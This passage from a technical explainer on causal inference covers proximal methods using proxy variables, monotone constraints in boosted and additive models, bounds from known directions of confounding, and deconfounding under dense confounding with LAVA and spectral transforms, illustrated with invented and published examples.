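The true effect of X on Y, with Z and W held fixed, is 1 in every row. In the last row, the two-stage method estimates an effect of 0, while the ordinary regression is off by only a quarter.

The third row shows why. If Z affects Y, the ordinary regression includes that effect in the coefficient on Z, so it does not bias the coefficient on X. The two-stage method assumes that Z's whole relationship with Y comes from U, so it overestimates U's effect on Y and subtracts too much. *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions* gives formulas for this kind of error in linear models.

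### From the small example to proximal causal inference

Statisticians have extended this idea to categories, curves and treatments that change over time. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derived conditions under which proxies of a hidden confounder are enough to recover a causal effect, in some cases without an outside study of the proxies' accuracy. Their general method first works out how the proxy depends on the confounder. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved that this step is unnecessary because the unknown error rates cancel out. Their method also allows W to affect the outcome directly, which Kuroki and Pearl's general method does not. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues later developed the approach as proximal causal learning, which most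 researchers now call proximal causal inference.

In the invented night-light figures, the light has no effect, but controlling for whether a parent wears glasses left a false difference of 8.6 percentage points. Suppose an optician's records provide a second yes-or-no proxy, which is also right for 80% of families and whose errors are independent of the first's. Adjusting for both proxies in the ordinary way still leaves a false difference of 6.2 points.

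The proximal method uses the optician's answer as Z and the glasses as W. It compares these groups:

| Night light | Optician's answer | Share with a parent who wears glasses | Share of children who are short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Short-sighted parent | 75.4% | 37.7% |
| Yes | No short-sighted parent | 45.7% | 22.9% |
| No | Short-sighted parent | 60% | 30% |
| No | No short-sighted parent | 26.7% | 13.3% |

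Among children with a night light, each extra percentage point who have a parent with glasses goes with an extra half a percentage point who are short-sighted. In the whole population, 50% of children have a parent who wears glasses. If the same were true of children with night lights, 25% of them would be short-sighted. The same calculation for children without night lights also gives 25%, so the estimated effect of the light is zero, which is correct.

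For other kinds of data, the analyst looks for a bridge function, which is a formula in X and W whose average matches the average outcome at every combination of X and Z. In the small example, the bridge function is X + 2W. The analyst then sets X to a chosen value and averages the formula over everyone's W, much as the adjustment formula averages over a measured confounder.

The method needs two kinds of condition. The first kind concerns independence:

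- Z may affect the treatment, but it must not affect the outcome except through the treatment. Its only other link to the outcome must be through the hidden confounder.
- W may affect the outcome, but neither the treatment nor Z may affect it. Its only link to them must also be through the hidden confounder.
- The hidden confounder, together with the measured ones, must account for all the confounding.

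*Regression-based proximal causal inference for right-censored time-to-event data* (2024) explains that epidemiologists call variables like Z negative control exposures and variables like W negative control outcomes. Epidemiologists have long used these variables to detect confounding, and the newer methods also use them to remove it.

The second kind is completeness, which means the proxies must vary enough to reflect every relevant difference in the confounder. If the confounder has three levels, such as no, one or two short-sighted parents, a yes-or-no proxy is too coarse, because different mixes of the three levels can produce the same share of yes answers. Each proxy needs at least as many categories as the confounder, and combining several proxies is one way to get enough categories.

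If Z is too coarse, the analyst may still be able to test whether the treatment has any effect. Miao and colleagues show that if the treatment has no effect, differences in W across the combinations of treatment and Z must fully account for the differences in the outcome. Outcome differences that W cannot account for are evidence of an effect, but not of its size. The test still needs a sufficiently detailed W and enough combinations of treatment and Z.

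### Right heart catheterisation

The standard test case is a study of 5,735 critically ill patients in American hospitals. Within their first 24 hours in intensive care, 2,184 of them underwent right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart and the artery to the lungs to measure how well both are working. The question is how the procedure affected survival over the next 30 days.

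The study recorded 73 facts about each patient, including ten results from blood tests. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues treated the blood tests as possible proxies, because each shows a patient's changing condition at one moment. They kept the four that were most strongly related to both catheterisation and survival, and used a simple rule based on the strength of those relationships to sort them into Z and W. Two measures of oxygen and carbon dioxide went into Z, and the blood's acidity (pH) and proportion of red cells went into W.

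An ordinary regression estimated that catheterisation shortened survival by 1.25 days out of 30, with a standard error of 0.28. The two-stage method estimated a loss of 1.80 days, with a standard error of 0.43. The evidence that hidden confounding explains the difference is not strong, because the coefficient on predicted pH, which should be zero without hidden confounding, was only about 1.9 standard errors from zero.

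Other researchers have reanalysed the same data:

- Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies*, quote an analysis by Cui and colleagues that used more flexible methods. The estimate changed from −1.17 days to −1.66.
- *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* (2024) looks only at whether patients survived for 30 days. Catheterisation again appeared more harmful than in a standard analysis.
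- *Causal Inference Under Unmeasured Confounding With Negative Controls* (2021) reports estimates from neural networks with the same four proxies. They remained negative in every robustness check.
- *Design-Assisted Regression* (2026) gives −0.486 for ordinary regression and −1.066 for the two-stage method. Both are closer to zero than the original estimates, but the change is in the same direction.

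The agreement between these analyses is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use the same patients and several use the same proxies. If the proxies are invalid, the results can all be wrong in the same way.

The estimate also moved in a surprising direction, further from zero. The usual worry about this study is that doctors catheterised the sickest patients, which would make the procedure look more harmful than it is, so removing that bias should move the estimate towards zero. One possible explanation is that, among patients whose records looked equally bad, doctors avoided catheterising those they thought were beyond help. But the same change could come from proxies that violate the method's assumptions, and we cannot tell from the estimates which explanation is right.

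These proxies may be unreliable for two reasons. Carbon dioxide makes blood more acidic, so a brief rise in a patient's carbon dioxide would show up in both Z and W, like the correlated errors in the small example. The blood tests and the catheterisation also took place within the same 24 hours. If doctors inserted the catheter before some of the tests, the procedure or the treatment that followed could have affected W.

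In a second application, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues studied methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, in 1,010 patients. A standard analysis estimated 0.23 fewer tender joints at the end of the year for each of two time points at which a patient was taking the drug. With a health questionnaire as Z and earlier joint counts as W, the estimate was 0.37 fewer. This change is in the expected direction if doctors prescribed methotrexate mainly to patients with worse arthritis, because removing the bias should then make the drug look better.

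### Some of the proxies may be invalid

An analyst with many candidate proxies may be able to check them against one another. In the small example, the ratio of Z's two coefficients was 2. Any other valid proxy in Z's role would give the same ratio, but one that affects Y directly usually would not. Rakshit and colleagues start from the median of these ratios, which is correct in large samples if more than half of the candidates are valid. They then identify the proxies that seem to affect Y directly and treat them as ordinary controls.

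The new method was tested on simulated data with ten candidates for Z, three of which affected the outcome. With 2,500 cases, ordinary regression had a bias of 0.607. A two-stage method that treated all ten candidates as valid had a bias of 0.156, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true effect. The new method had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time.

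Invalid candidates for W were a bigger problem. When three of the ten candidates for each role were invalid, the new method still had a bias of only 0.014. When five candidates for Z and six for W were invalid, so that neither role had a valid majority, the bias was −1.302, about twice as large as that of ordinary regression in the earlier simulations.

For the catheterisation data, Rakshit and colleagues used each of the ten blood tests as W in turn and the other nine as candidates for Z. The ten estimates ranged from −1.31 to −1.81 days, with a median of −1.40. The method flagged bilirubin, a marker of liver function, every time it was a candidate, and pH in eight runs out of nine. This doesn't disqualify pH from its original role, because W is allowed to affect the outcome. But using the median of all ten estimates requires most of the tests to be valid in both roles, meaning they affect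 neither the treatment nor the outcome. That is a demanding assumption, because doctors in intensive care look at blood tests when they decide what to do.

*Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) describes a method that can allow fewer than half of the candidates for Z to be valid. The analyst assumes that at least a certain number are valid, but does not have to say which ones. If the analyst repeats the calculation with different minimums, the estimate should stay about the same as long as none of them exceeds the true number, so a large change is a warning that a minimum may be too high. The method still needs a valid W.

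A proxy can also be valid but weak. If Z's error variance in the small example were 9 instead of 1, the two-stage method would still be right on average in very large samples. But with 100 cases, the confidence interval would be about 1 ± 1.4, too wide to tell whether X has any effect. The method divides by Z's coefficient for W, which would be only about 0.05, so a small error in that coefficient would change the result greatly. Similarly, in flexible versions, a small error in the data can greatly change the estimated bridge function. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) addresses weak proxies.

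### Can anyone test the conditions?

Miao and colleagues note that an analyst can check whether W and Z are related among cases with the same treatment. If they are unrelated, the method cannot work. But a relationship doesn't prove that they are good proxies, because two proxies that share an error are also related, and an exact copy passes the check too. The check also can't show how many levels the hidden confounder has, so the analyst has to assume that the proxies are detailed enough.

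Nobody can test the independence conditions directly, because they describe how the proxies behave among cases with the same value of an unmeasured variable. According to Yu and colleagues, existing data-driven tests rely on strict assumptions of their own and can validate only proxies that affect neither the treatment nor the outcome. Agreement among several proxies is reassuring but doesn't prove that the conditions hold, since the proxies may all share the same fault.

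Critics can therefore object that the method replaces one untestable assumption with several others. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues accept that the new assumptions are untestable but argue that they are easier to judge. An expert may not know whether 73 recorded variables capture all the confounding, but may know whether a particular blood test could affect survival. This argument is convincing only if the analyst used that kind of knowledge to choose the proxies. In the catheterisation study, the researchers assumed that all four tests were equally likely to suit either role and used the strength of the correlations to assign the roles.

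The timing of the measurements can provide better support. Tomorrow's air pollution cannot have put someone in hospital today, so it can serve as Z in a study of pollution and hospital admissions, while admissions before the pollution can serve as W. A flu vaccine cannot prevent hospital stays that happened before the flu season. Yu and colleagues cite a study that used such earlier stays as W and found signs of hidden confounding in estimates of the vaccine's benefit to older people. Timing rules out only some of the forbidden links, because an earlier hospital stay might still affect whether someone gets vaccinated, and then W would have a link to the treatment that doesn't go through the hidden confounder.

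## Does constraining an input remove the distortion?

An analyst who has no proxy for the hidden confounder may still know the direction of X's effect. A lender, for example, may be sure that missing more payments never makes a borrower less likely to default. Most boosting programs let the analyst express this knowledge as a monotone constraint, a rule that the prediction may only rise, or only fall, as an input increases. The constraint can stop a model from learning an effect in the wrong direction, but it contains no information about the effect's size.

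### How a model obeys a monotone constraint

A model is increasing in X if raising X while holding the other inputs fixed never lowers the prediction. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) lists four ways to achieve this: restricting the form of the model, editing it after training, penalising violations during training, or relabelling the training data.

Boosted trees enforce the constraint by restricting the form of the model. A tree splits the cases at some value of X and predicts a number for each side. If X may only raise the prediction and the upper side would get the lower number, the program rejects the split. Later splits on other inputs could still push some predictions on the lower side above some on the upper side. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) explains that XGBoost and LightGBM therefore also limit the numbers that later splits can produce.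 For example, if the first split predicts 10 below the cut-off and 14 above it, the program can make 12 a ceiling for everything on the lower side and a floor for everything on the upper side. A boosted model adds up many such trees, and *DISSOLVR* (2026), a paper on predicting solubility, proves that the sum obeys the constraint if every tree does.

Isotonic regression edits a curve after training. It finds the closest curve that never falls by replacing neighbouring values that are in the wrong order with their average, weighted by the number of cases. If a curve has the values 1, 3 and 2 in three equally common ranges of X, the new values are 1, 2.5 and 2.5. InterpretML, the software for explainable boosting machines, has a function that does this. According to the *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation page, the function uses a rank correlation to choose whether the curve should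 rise or fall, unless the user specifies a direction. If a hidden confounder has reversed the curve, this automatic choice is likely to be wrong.

### Constraining one of two copies

In the online discussion that Garve started, Rich Caruana described a problem with applying constraints during training. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of an input, and an analyst who doesn't know this constrains only one of them. The model will satisfy the constraint on that copy but offset its effect through the other.

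In the reversed version of the small example, U's coefficient is −4 and a model without U learns a slope of −1 instead of 1. Suppose the data contain X twice, as X₁ and X₂, and the analyst correctly requires the slope on X₁ to be zero or positive. As with the copied proxy, only the sum of the two slopes affects the fit, so the model can satisfy the constraint with slopes of 0 and −1, or 1 and −2. Because X₁ and X₂ always rise together, the prediction still falls by 1 whenever X rises by 1. If the slopes happen to be 1 and −2, the plot for X₁ will show the correct causal effect, but only by chance.

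*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of ambiguity, which statisticians call concurvity. It arises when some set of curves, not all flat, adds up to zero in every case, so an analyst can add those curves to an additive model without changing any prediction. The paper proposes a penalty on correlations between the values of the model's curves, which pushes the model to use only one of two copies. In the example, the penalty would favour slopes of 0 and −1. This would make the negative effect visible but would not bring the total any closer to 1.

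The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the inputs are only correlated. Suppose X₂ equals X₁ plus an independent error with variance 1. With the constraint on X₁, the best linear fit has a slope of 0 on X₁ and −0.67 on X₂. If X₁ were the only input, the constraint would raise the mean squared error from 9 to 11. Including X₂ limits the increase to 9.67, recovering two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

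One pair of slopes is now the best, but if X₂ is nearly a copy, other pairs are almost as good. With an error variance of 0.01, slopes of 0 and −1 give a mean squared error of 9.01, and slopes of 1 and −2 give 9.04.

A table of correlations will not always reveal such inputs. In one experiment by Siems and colleagues, one input is a normally distributed variable and the other is its absolute value. The two are uncorrelated, but a curve for the first input can reproduce the second exactly.

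### Should the analyst constrain the model during training or edit it afterwards?

InterpretML's maintainers generally recommend editing the curves after training. Their *What the FAQ* explains that the model then can't compensate through other inputs, because it has already learned their curves. The table shows what would happen if the reversed example had two exact copies of X and the program initially split the effect equally between them.

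| Approach | Slope on X₁ | Slope on X₂ | Change in prediction when X rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Constrain X₁ during training | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Flatten X₁ after training | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Constrain both during training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Editing X₁ afterwards removes only half of the negative effect, because X₂ keeps its half. Analysts therefore need to find the related inputs whichever method they use. They also need to leave out terms that combine X with another input, because the editing function changes one curve at a time and does not adjust those terms.

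Several users preferred constraining the model during training to editing it afterward. Garve objected that editing only changes the model's output, like replacing every negative prediction with zero. Another user pointed out that if a curve has a large downward step, it is unclear whether to lower the left side or raise the right. A third worked in a regulated industry and needed every input's effect to be monotone. Lenders have to explain refusals, and a U-shaped curve for debt could produce the explanation that an applicant's debt was both too high and too low.

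Caruana agreed that training with constraints is the best approach if every input needs one. InterpretML later added this option, but its maintainers still recommend editing the model after training in most cases. The exceptions are exploratory work and cases where the user is completely sure that the true relationship is monotone, as in some physical systems.

A constraint can also supply information that the data lack. *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) gives an invented example in which borrowers have payments that are one or two months late, but no borrower in the data has one of each. An additive model fits all the recorded borrowers perfectly, but it predicts a 50% chance of default for a borrower with one of each and 40% for a borrower with two payments that are two months late. A borrower could then improve their score by delaying a payment.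 Requiring the model to always count a later payment more heavily against the borrower prevents this.

### What a correct constraint changes

If confounding exaggerates an effect without changing its sign, a monotone constraint does not remove the distortion. In the original small example, the learned slope is 2 and the causal effect is 1. Both are positive, so a model whose predictions must rise with X will still learn 2. In the simulation, the estimated value of a degree would likewise stay at about 3.0 instead of falling to 2.0.

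If confounding reverses the effect, a correct constraint helps but does not recover the true slope. In the reversed example, the average outcome falls steadily as X rises. The closest curve that never falls is a flat line, so the constrained model learns that X has no effect. The table compares this model with the unconstrained model and a model that has the causal slope.

| Slope on X | Mean squared error on new cases from the same population | Mean squared error when someone assigns X at random |
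|---|---|---|
| −1 (learned without a constraint) | 9 | 25 |
| 0 (learned with the constraint) | 11 | 19 |
| 1 (causal effect) | 17 | 17 |

The constraint moves the slope halfway to the truth only because of the numbers in this example. If X's causal effect were 10 and the learned effect were −1, the constrained slope would still be 0.

A constraint on a different input can also undo bias amplification. When the original example includes E, the part of X unrelated to U, the model learns 3X − 2E. An analyst who knows that E never lowers Y can require the slope on E to be zero or positive. That slope then becomes 0, and the slope on X returns from 3 to 2. The constraint removes the extra bias from adding E, but the original bias remains.

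When treatment causes the distortion, the constrained curve may not estimate anything useful. In the earlier invented example, doctors treat everyone at level 4 or above, and the observed risk drops from 20% to 10% at that level. If patients are spread evenly over levels 0 to 8, isotonic regression replaces the drop with a flat stretch at about 14%, from level 2.8 to level 5.7. At level 5, the risk is 25% without treatment and 12.5% with it, so the curve's estimate of about 14% is wrong for both.

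The accuracy lost to a constraint is a poor guide to whether the constraint corrected anything. Koklev compared constrained and unconstrained boosting on five credit datasets, using three programs. The relative loss in AUC ranged from about zero, on a dataset of about a million loans with three constrained inputs, to 2.9%, on a bankruptcy dataset with 41 of its 64 inputs constrained. A small loss may mean that the constraint agreed with a pattern already in the data, including one that confounding had exaggerated. A correct constraint can also make ordinary predictions worse, as it does in the reversed example.

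Koklev also checked each constraint's direction against the training data and left an input unconstrained if the evidence was mixed. This is sensible for a lender that wants accurate and explainable scores, but an analyst who does this will seldom constrain an input when confounding has reversed its effect, which is the case where a constraint could help.

### How known directions can limit an effect

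Knowing the direction of the confounding can be more useful than knowing only the direction of X's effect. In 2008, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proved that comparing treated and untreated people either overstates the treatment's effect or gets it right if increases in the hidden confounder never lower the chance of treatment or the average outcome in either group.

Because the confounder makes treatment more likely, treated people tend to have higher values of it than the whole population, and untreated people tend to have lower values. Since the confounder also raises the outcome, the treated group's average outcome is at least as high as it would be if everyone were treated, and the untreated group's is no higher than it would be if no one were. The difference between the two groups is therefore at least as large as the true effect. If the confounder raises the chance of treatment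 but lowers the outcome, or the other way round, the comparison understates the effect.

The result can fail when several hidden confounders are related to one another. Suppose two of them each raise both the chance of treatment and the outcome, but one mainly affects treatment and the other mainly affects the outcome. If people with a high value of one tend to have a low value of the other, the overall bias can be negative.

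In 1997, the economist Charles Manski worked out what an analyst can conclude if a treatment never lowers anyone's outcome, an assumption he called monotone treatment response. The invented night-light figures illustrate his bounds. In them, 40% of children sleep with a light on, and 32.5% of these children become short-sighted, compared with 20% of the others.

Without assumptions, we know nothing about how the 60% who slept in darkness would have fared with a light. If every child slept with a light on, the share who became short-sighted could be anything from 13% (40% × 32.5%) to 73%. If every child slept in darkness, it could be anything from 12% to 52%. The effect of the light could therefore be anywhere from −39 to +61 percentage points.

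Now suppose that a night light never prevents short-sightedness. Every child who would be short-sighted in darkness is then among the 25% who are short-sighted now, and all of that 25% would be short-sighted with a light. So the share would be at least 25% if every child had a light and at most 25% if none did. The effect must therefore lie between 0 and 61 percentage points. The assumption rules out negative effects but does not lower the upper limit.

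Manski and John Pepper later added an assumption about who gets the treatment. In this example, it would mean that if all children had the same lighting, those who actually sleep with a light on would be at least as likely, on average, to become short-sighted as those who do not. The share of children who become short-sighted would then be at most 32.5% if every child had a light and at least 20% if none did, so the upper limit on the effect falls to 12.5 percentage points. This limit equals the raw difference between the two groups and is the same as the one from VanderWeele's result, although the true effect in the invented figures is zero.

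In the original small example, an analyst who knows that X does not lower Y and that U raises both X and Y can conclude that the effect of X lies between 0 and 2. In the reversed example, the bias is negative, so the true effect is at least −1. Knowing that X does not lower Y raises this minimum to 0, but neither fact sets a maximum. Known directions therefore give a narrower range when confounding has exaggerated the effect, which is also when a monotone constraint leaves the estimate unchanged.

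### Forcing predictions to be unrelated to a recorded confounder

Researchers also use constraints when the confounder is in the data. A neural network can often infer a patient's age or sex from a brain scan and use it to predict a disease. Many methods try to prevent this by making the network's predictions uncorrelated with age or sex. Some subtract the part of the predictions that correlates with the confounder after training. Others, called adversarial methods, penalise the network during training if its predictions reveal the confounder.

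Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that these methods usually miss the effect of X. Suppose the effects of X and U add up, as in their theorem on omitted variable bias, and that f_X(X) is the effect of X. They split it into two parts:

- M = E[f_X(X) | U] is the part that U predicts. If U affects X, this includes the real effect that U has on the outcome through X.
- R = f_X(X) − M is the rest.

Let g be any prediction whose average is zero at every value of U. Their Proposition 2 shows that

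E[(g − f_X(X))²] = E[(g − R)²] + E[M²]

This holds because g and R both average zero at every value of U, so their difference is uncorrelated with M. The model's mean squared distance from the effect of X cannot be smaller than E[M²], however well the researcher trains the model.

In the small example, f_X(X) is X, M is U, and R is E. The variance of X is 2 and E[M²] is 1, so a prediction unrelated to U must leave out at least half of the variation in X's effect.

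The usual methods may not even recover R. The model without U predicts 2X, and the average of 2X at a given U is 2U. Subtracting that average from the prediction leaves 2E, which is unrelated to U but twice as large as R, so the bias remains. An adversarial method does no better, because the only function of X with the same average at every value of U is a constant. If the method enforces its constraint fully, the model learns nothing from X. A plain regression on X and U gives X + 2U, with the correct effect of 1 for X.

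Both methods recover R if the confounder is fully visible in the input. For example, doctors often draw marks next to suspicious moles, and those marks are visible in the photographs a network takes as input. Removing M may also be the goal in some fairness applications. But if age changes the brain in ways that raise the risk of a disease, removing everything related to age also discards those changes.

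### Adding the confounder to a network's last layer

Pfeuffer and colleagues propose treating the recorded confounder as an ordinary control. The last layer of a neural network is a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers have calculated from the image, so a researcher can treat it as a regression:

1. Train a network on the images alone, using part of the data.
2. Keep its features, and use the rest of the data to refit the last layer with the confounder as an additional input and a ridge penalty on the features.
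3. Repeat with the parts of the data in different roles, and average the resulting models.
4. To make a prediction for a new image, average the model's predictions over the confounder values in the training data.

The last step is much like the adjustment formula. The researchers use separate data for the first two steps because features that the network has fitted to a set of outcomes would bias a regression on those outcomes.

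When a flexible network is trained in full on images and age together, it can reproduce the effect of age from the image. Many ways of dividing the effect between the two inputs then fit the training data equally well, as with two copies of an input. Refitting only the last layer leaves far fewer ways to divide the effect, but this method still cannot separate the two effects if the image reveals the confounder perfectly.

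The researchers tested the method by predicting high alcohol consumption from brain scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They resampled the scans so that age was strongly related to drinking in the training data but unrelated to it in the test data. The table shows the average AUC on the test data.

| Training method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Scans only | 0.614 |
| Scans and age, training the whole network together | 0.612 |
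| Scans only, then subtract the part of the predictions related to age | 0.614 |
| Scans only, then erase linear information about age from the features | 0.642 |
| Refit the last layer on groups balanced by age and drinking | 0.672 |
| Refit the last layer with age, using the same data for both steps | 0.635 |
| Refit the last layer with age, using separate data and three rotations | 0.686 |

A network that the researchers trained on scans alone, without the artificial link between age and drinking, reached 0.702, so the new method recovered about four-fifths of the lost accuracy. Balancing the groups came closest to matching the new method, but it requires dividing age into bands and becomes impractical with many confounders.

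The experiment tests the model's predictions in a population where age and drinking are unrelated. It does not measure the accuracy of the learned effect, because nobody knows the true effect for real brain scans. The researchers also created the confounding themselves, using a variable they had recorded. Pfeuffer and colleagues say that confounding by unmeasured variables is outside the method's scope. In their simulations, as in the small example, controlling for a noisy measurement of the confounder removed only part of the bias.

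### Training a model to match a known effect

An analyst who knows more than the direction of an effect can build that knowledge into training. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this, called CREDO, in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*. The user supplies the expected shape of an input's effect, such as a straight line, a U-shaped curve or no effect. During training, CREDO penalizes the difference between the slope of the network's prediction and the slope of that shape at each data point.

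CREDO works well at making a network's learned effect match the intended shape. In a dataset on cars, an ordinary network learned that a larger engine improves mileage. With CREDO, the learned effect had the expected direction, and accuracy fell only from 88.05% to 87.34%.

But a network can be trained to match the shape the user specifies for an effect whether or not that shape is right. Kancheti and colleagues define the learned effect as the effect of an input on the network's output. Hidden confounders don't interfere with measuring it, because the output depends only on the recorded inputs. The effect on the real outcome is separate, and the researchers assume that the user's knowledge of it is correct.

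In the small example, a strong enough penalty would give the model whatever slope the user asked for. The mean squared error would rise from 3 to 5 whether the user correctly asked for a slope of 1 or wrongly asked for 3, so the user could not tell from a test score which slope was right.

When the user knows that an effect is linear but doesn't know its slope, Kancheti and colleagues suggest trying several slopes and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. They tested this on simulated data with a true slope of 2. Accuracy was highest, at 87.6%, with a target slope of 2, but it was at least 86.35% for all the other slopes they tried, from 1 to 3. However, the simulation had no hidden confounder, because the network received every variable that affected both the input and the outcome. In the small example, the same search would result in the biased slope of 2 rather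 than the causal slope of 1.

Incorrect knowledge can do damage without greatly reducing accuracy. In a further test, the researchers used American survey data to predict how much medical care people would need, and deliberately gave the network wrong slopes for the effect of race. Accuracy was 86.04% when they asked for no effect, 85.00% for a slope of −2, and 83.40% for a slope of 3. An analyst who saw only one of these figures would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

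The user's knowledge can also be correct but apply to a different question. If a hospital trained a network to match the doctors' belief about asthma and pneumonia, the network could overestimate the risk for asthma patients who will go straight to intensive care.

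## Can a hidden cause shared by many inputs be separated out?

If a hidden cause affects many inputs, which statisticians call dense confounding, the inputs tend to rise and fall together. Several methods use this shared movement to separate the effects of the inputs from the effect of the hidden cause. They work if a few inputs have large effects of their own and the confounding adds only a little to each input's coefficient.

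### Ancestry in genetic studies

Geneticists search for variants that affect a trait by testing many thousands of positions in the genome. Many variants differ in frequency between groups whose ancestors came from different regions, and the groups' diets may differ too. If diet affects height, ancestry is a hidden confounder, because any variant more common in the taller group will be associated with height even if it has no effect on it.

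Ancestry is detectable in genetic data because it shifts many variants at once. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of inputs that varies most from person to person, then the most variable combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first few components often correlate with ancestry, so geneticists control for them when testing each variant.

The small example shows why this can work. Let there be 100 inputs, X₁ to X₁₀₀, each equal to U plus its own independent error with variance 1. As before, Y = X₁ + 2U + noise, so only X₁ affects Y. The first component is proportional to the average of the inputs, which equals U plus an error with a variance of only 0.01. A regression of Y on X₁ and this average gives

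X₁ + 1.98 × average

The coefficient on X₁ is exactly 1, its causal effect, but only because the other 99 inputs have no effect. In this regression, the coefficient on X₁ equals its own effect minus the average effect of the other inputs. If each of the others raised Y by 0.5, the estimate would be 0.5 instead of 1. The adjustment is therefore most convincing when most variants have no effect on the trait.

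### LAVA enters every input twice

In a regression of Y on all 100 inputs, the omitted variable bias formula gives each coefficient a bias of 2/101, or about 0.02. The model therefore learns 1.02 for X₁ and 0.02 for each of the others. The causal part of these coefficients is sparse (zero for every input except X₁), while the confounding part is dense (small but nonzero for every input).

Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao (2015), in *A lava attack on the recovery of sums*, introduced a method for this mixture of sparse and dense coefficients. LAVA in effect enters every input twice, with a sparse coefficient βⱼ on one copy and a dense coefficient bⱼ on the other. It chooses them to minimise

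average of (Y − Σ Xⱼ(βⱼ + bⱼ))² + λ₁ Σ |βⱼ| + λ₂ Σ bⱼ²

As with any exact copies, only the sum βⱼ + bⱼ affects the predictions, so the penalties determine how it is split. The squared penalty is larger for one large coefficient than for many small ones. A single coefficient of 1 adds λ₂ to the penalty, while a hundred coefficients of 0.02 add 0.04λ₂ in total.

Suppose the penalties are light enough to leave the sums of the dense and sparse coefficients almost unchanged. If an input has a positive total coefficient t, its dense coefficient in LAVA is the b that minimises λ₁(t − b) + λ₂b², and its sparse coefficient is t − b. Increasing b lowers the first term at a rate of λ₁ and raises the second at a rate of 2λ₂b. The dense coefficient therefore equals t up to a cut-off of λ₁/(2λ₂), and the sparse coefficient is any excess.

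| Cut-off | Sparse coefficient on X₁ (true effect: 1) | Sparse coefficient on each other input (true effect: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0 |

LAVA recovers the causal effects if the cut-off is right. If it put equal squared penalties on the two parts of each coefficient, it would split the total evenly between them, as ridge regression does with two copies of the same input.

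The unequal penalties reflect an assumption about the effects that the data cannot confirm. Suppose U had no direct effect on Y, the true effects were 1.02 for X₁ and 0.02 for each of the other inputs, and the noise had a variance of 1.04. The inputs and the outcome would then have exactly the same joint distribution as before. LAVA would give the same answer, but it would be discarding 99 real effects. LAVA recovers the sum of the two parts, and Chernozhukov and colleagues, who designed it for prediction, say that the parts cannot be recovered separately in their framework.

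The split also fails if the confounding isn't dense. If U affected only X₁, as in the original small example, the total coefficient on X₁ would be 2, and a cut-off of 0.02 would reduce it only to 1.98.

Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, proved that an analyst can recover the sparse part under stronger assumptions. Each confounder must affect so many inputs that the false coefficients shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In the small example, the squares of the false coefficients sum to about 4/p for p inputs. With a fixed number of inputs, some error remains however large the sample is.

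### Shrinking the directions that vary most

LAVA has an equivalent form that needs no copies. Let X be the table of inputs, with a row for each case and a column for each input, centred so that each column averages zero. The singular value decomposition writes this table as

X = L D Rᵀ

Each column of R is a direction, a weighted combination of the inputs called a principal component. The matching column of L gives each case's position along that direction, on a standard scale. D contains the singular values, d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ …, which measure how much the cases vary along each direction.

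In the small example with 1,000 cases, the leading direction gives every input about the same weight and has a singular value of about 318. The other 99 singular values lie between about 22 and 42. The confounding adds the same amount to every coefficient, so it lies almost entirely along the leading direction. About half the variance of X₁'s own effect lies along the leading direction, and the rest lies along the others.

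To see what LAVA does to each direction, take the part of Y that the sparse coefficients have not explained, and call its size along a direction r. A dense coefficient c along that direction leaves an error of (r − dc)² and adds a penalty of nλ₂c², where n is the number of cases. The best c brings the total down to

r² · nλ₂ / (nλ₂ + d²)

The fraction after r² is the direction's weight, w. Multiplying the data along each direction by √w and then running an ordinary lasso therefore gives LAVA's sparse coefficients.

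Principal component adjustment and a method called the Trim transform also change the singular values and leave the directions alone:

- Principal component adjustment sets the first few singular values to 0.
- The Trim transform, which Ćevid and colleagues introduced, replaces d with min(d, τ), where τ is usually the median singular value.
- LAVA replaces d with d√(nλ₂ / (nλ₂ + d²)).

The table applies them to the small example. For LAVA, it uses Ćevid and colleagues' rule of setting nλ₂ to the square of the median singular value. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) notes that LAVA and Trim are similar with this choice.

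| | No change | One component removed | Trim | LAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading singular value | 318 | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Largest of the others | 42 | 42 | 31 | 25 |
| Typical singular value | 31 | 31 | 31 | 22 |
| Slope from a regression on X₁ alone | 2 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

All three methods remove almost all the bias from a regression that uses only X₁. But if the analyst regresses the transformed outcome on all 100 transformed inputs without a penalty, Trim and LAVA make no difference on average, and the coefficients are again 1.02 and 0.02. The transformation helps only when something else, such as a lasso penalty, pushes the model towards using few inputs.

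Ćevid and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 200 cases, 600 inputs and, by default, six confounders. The confounding badly affected the plain lasso. Removing exactly as many principal components as there were confounders worked well, but removing too few produced much larger errors. Trim and LAVA don't require knowing the number of confounders, and they were about as accurate as the lasso when there was no confounding.

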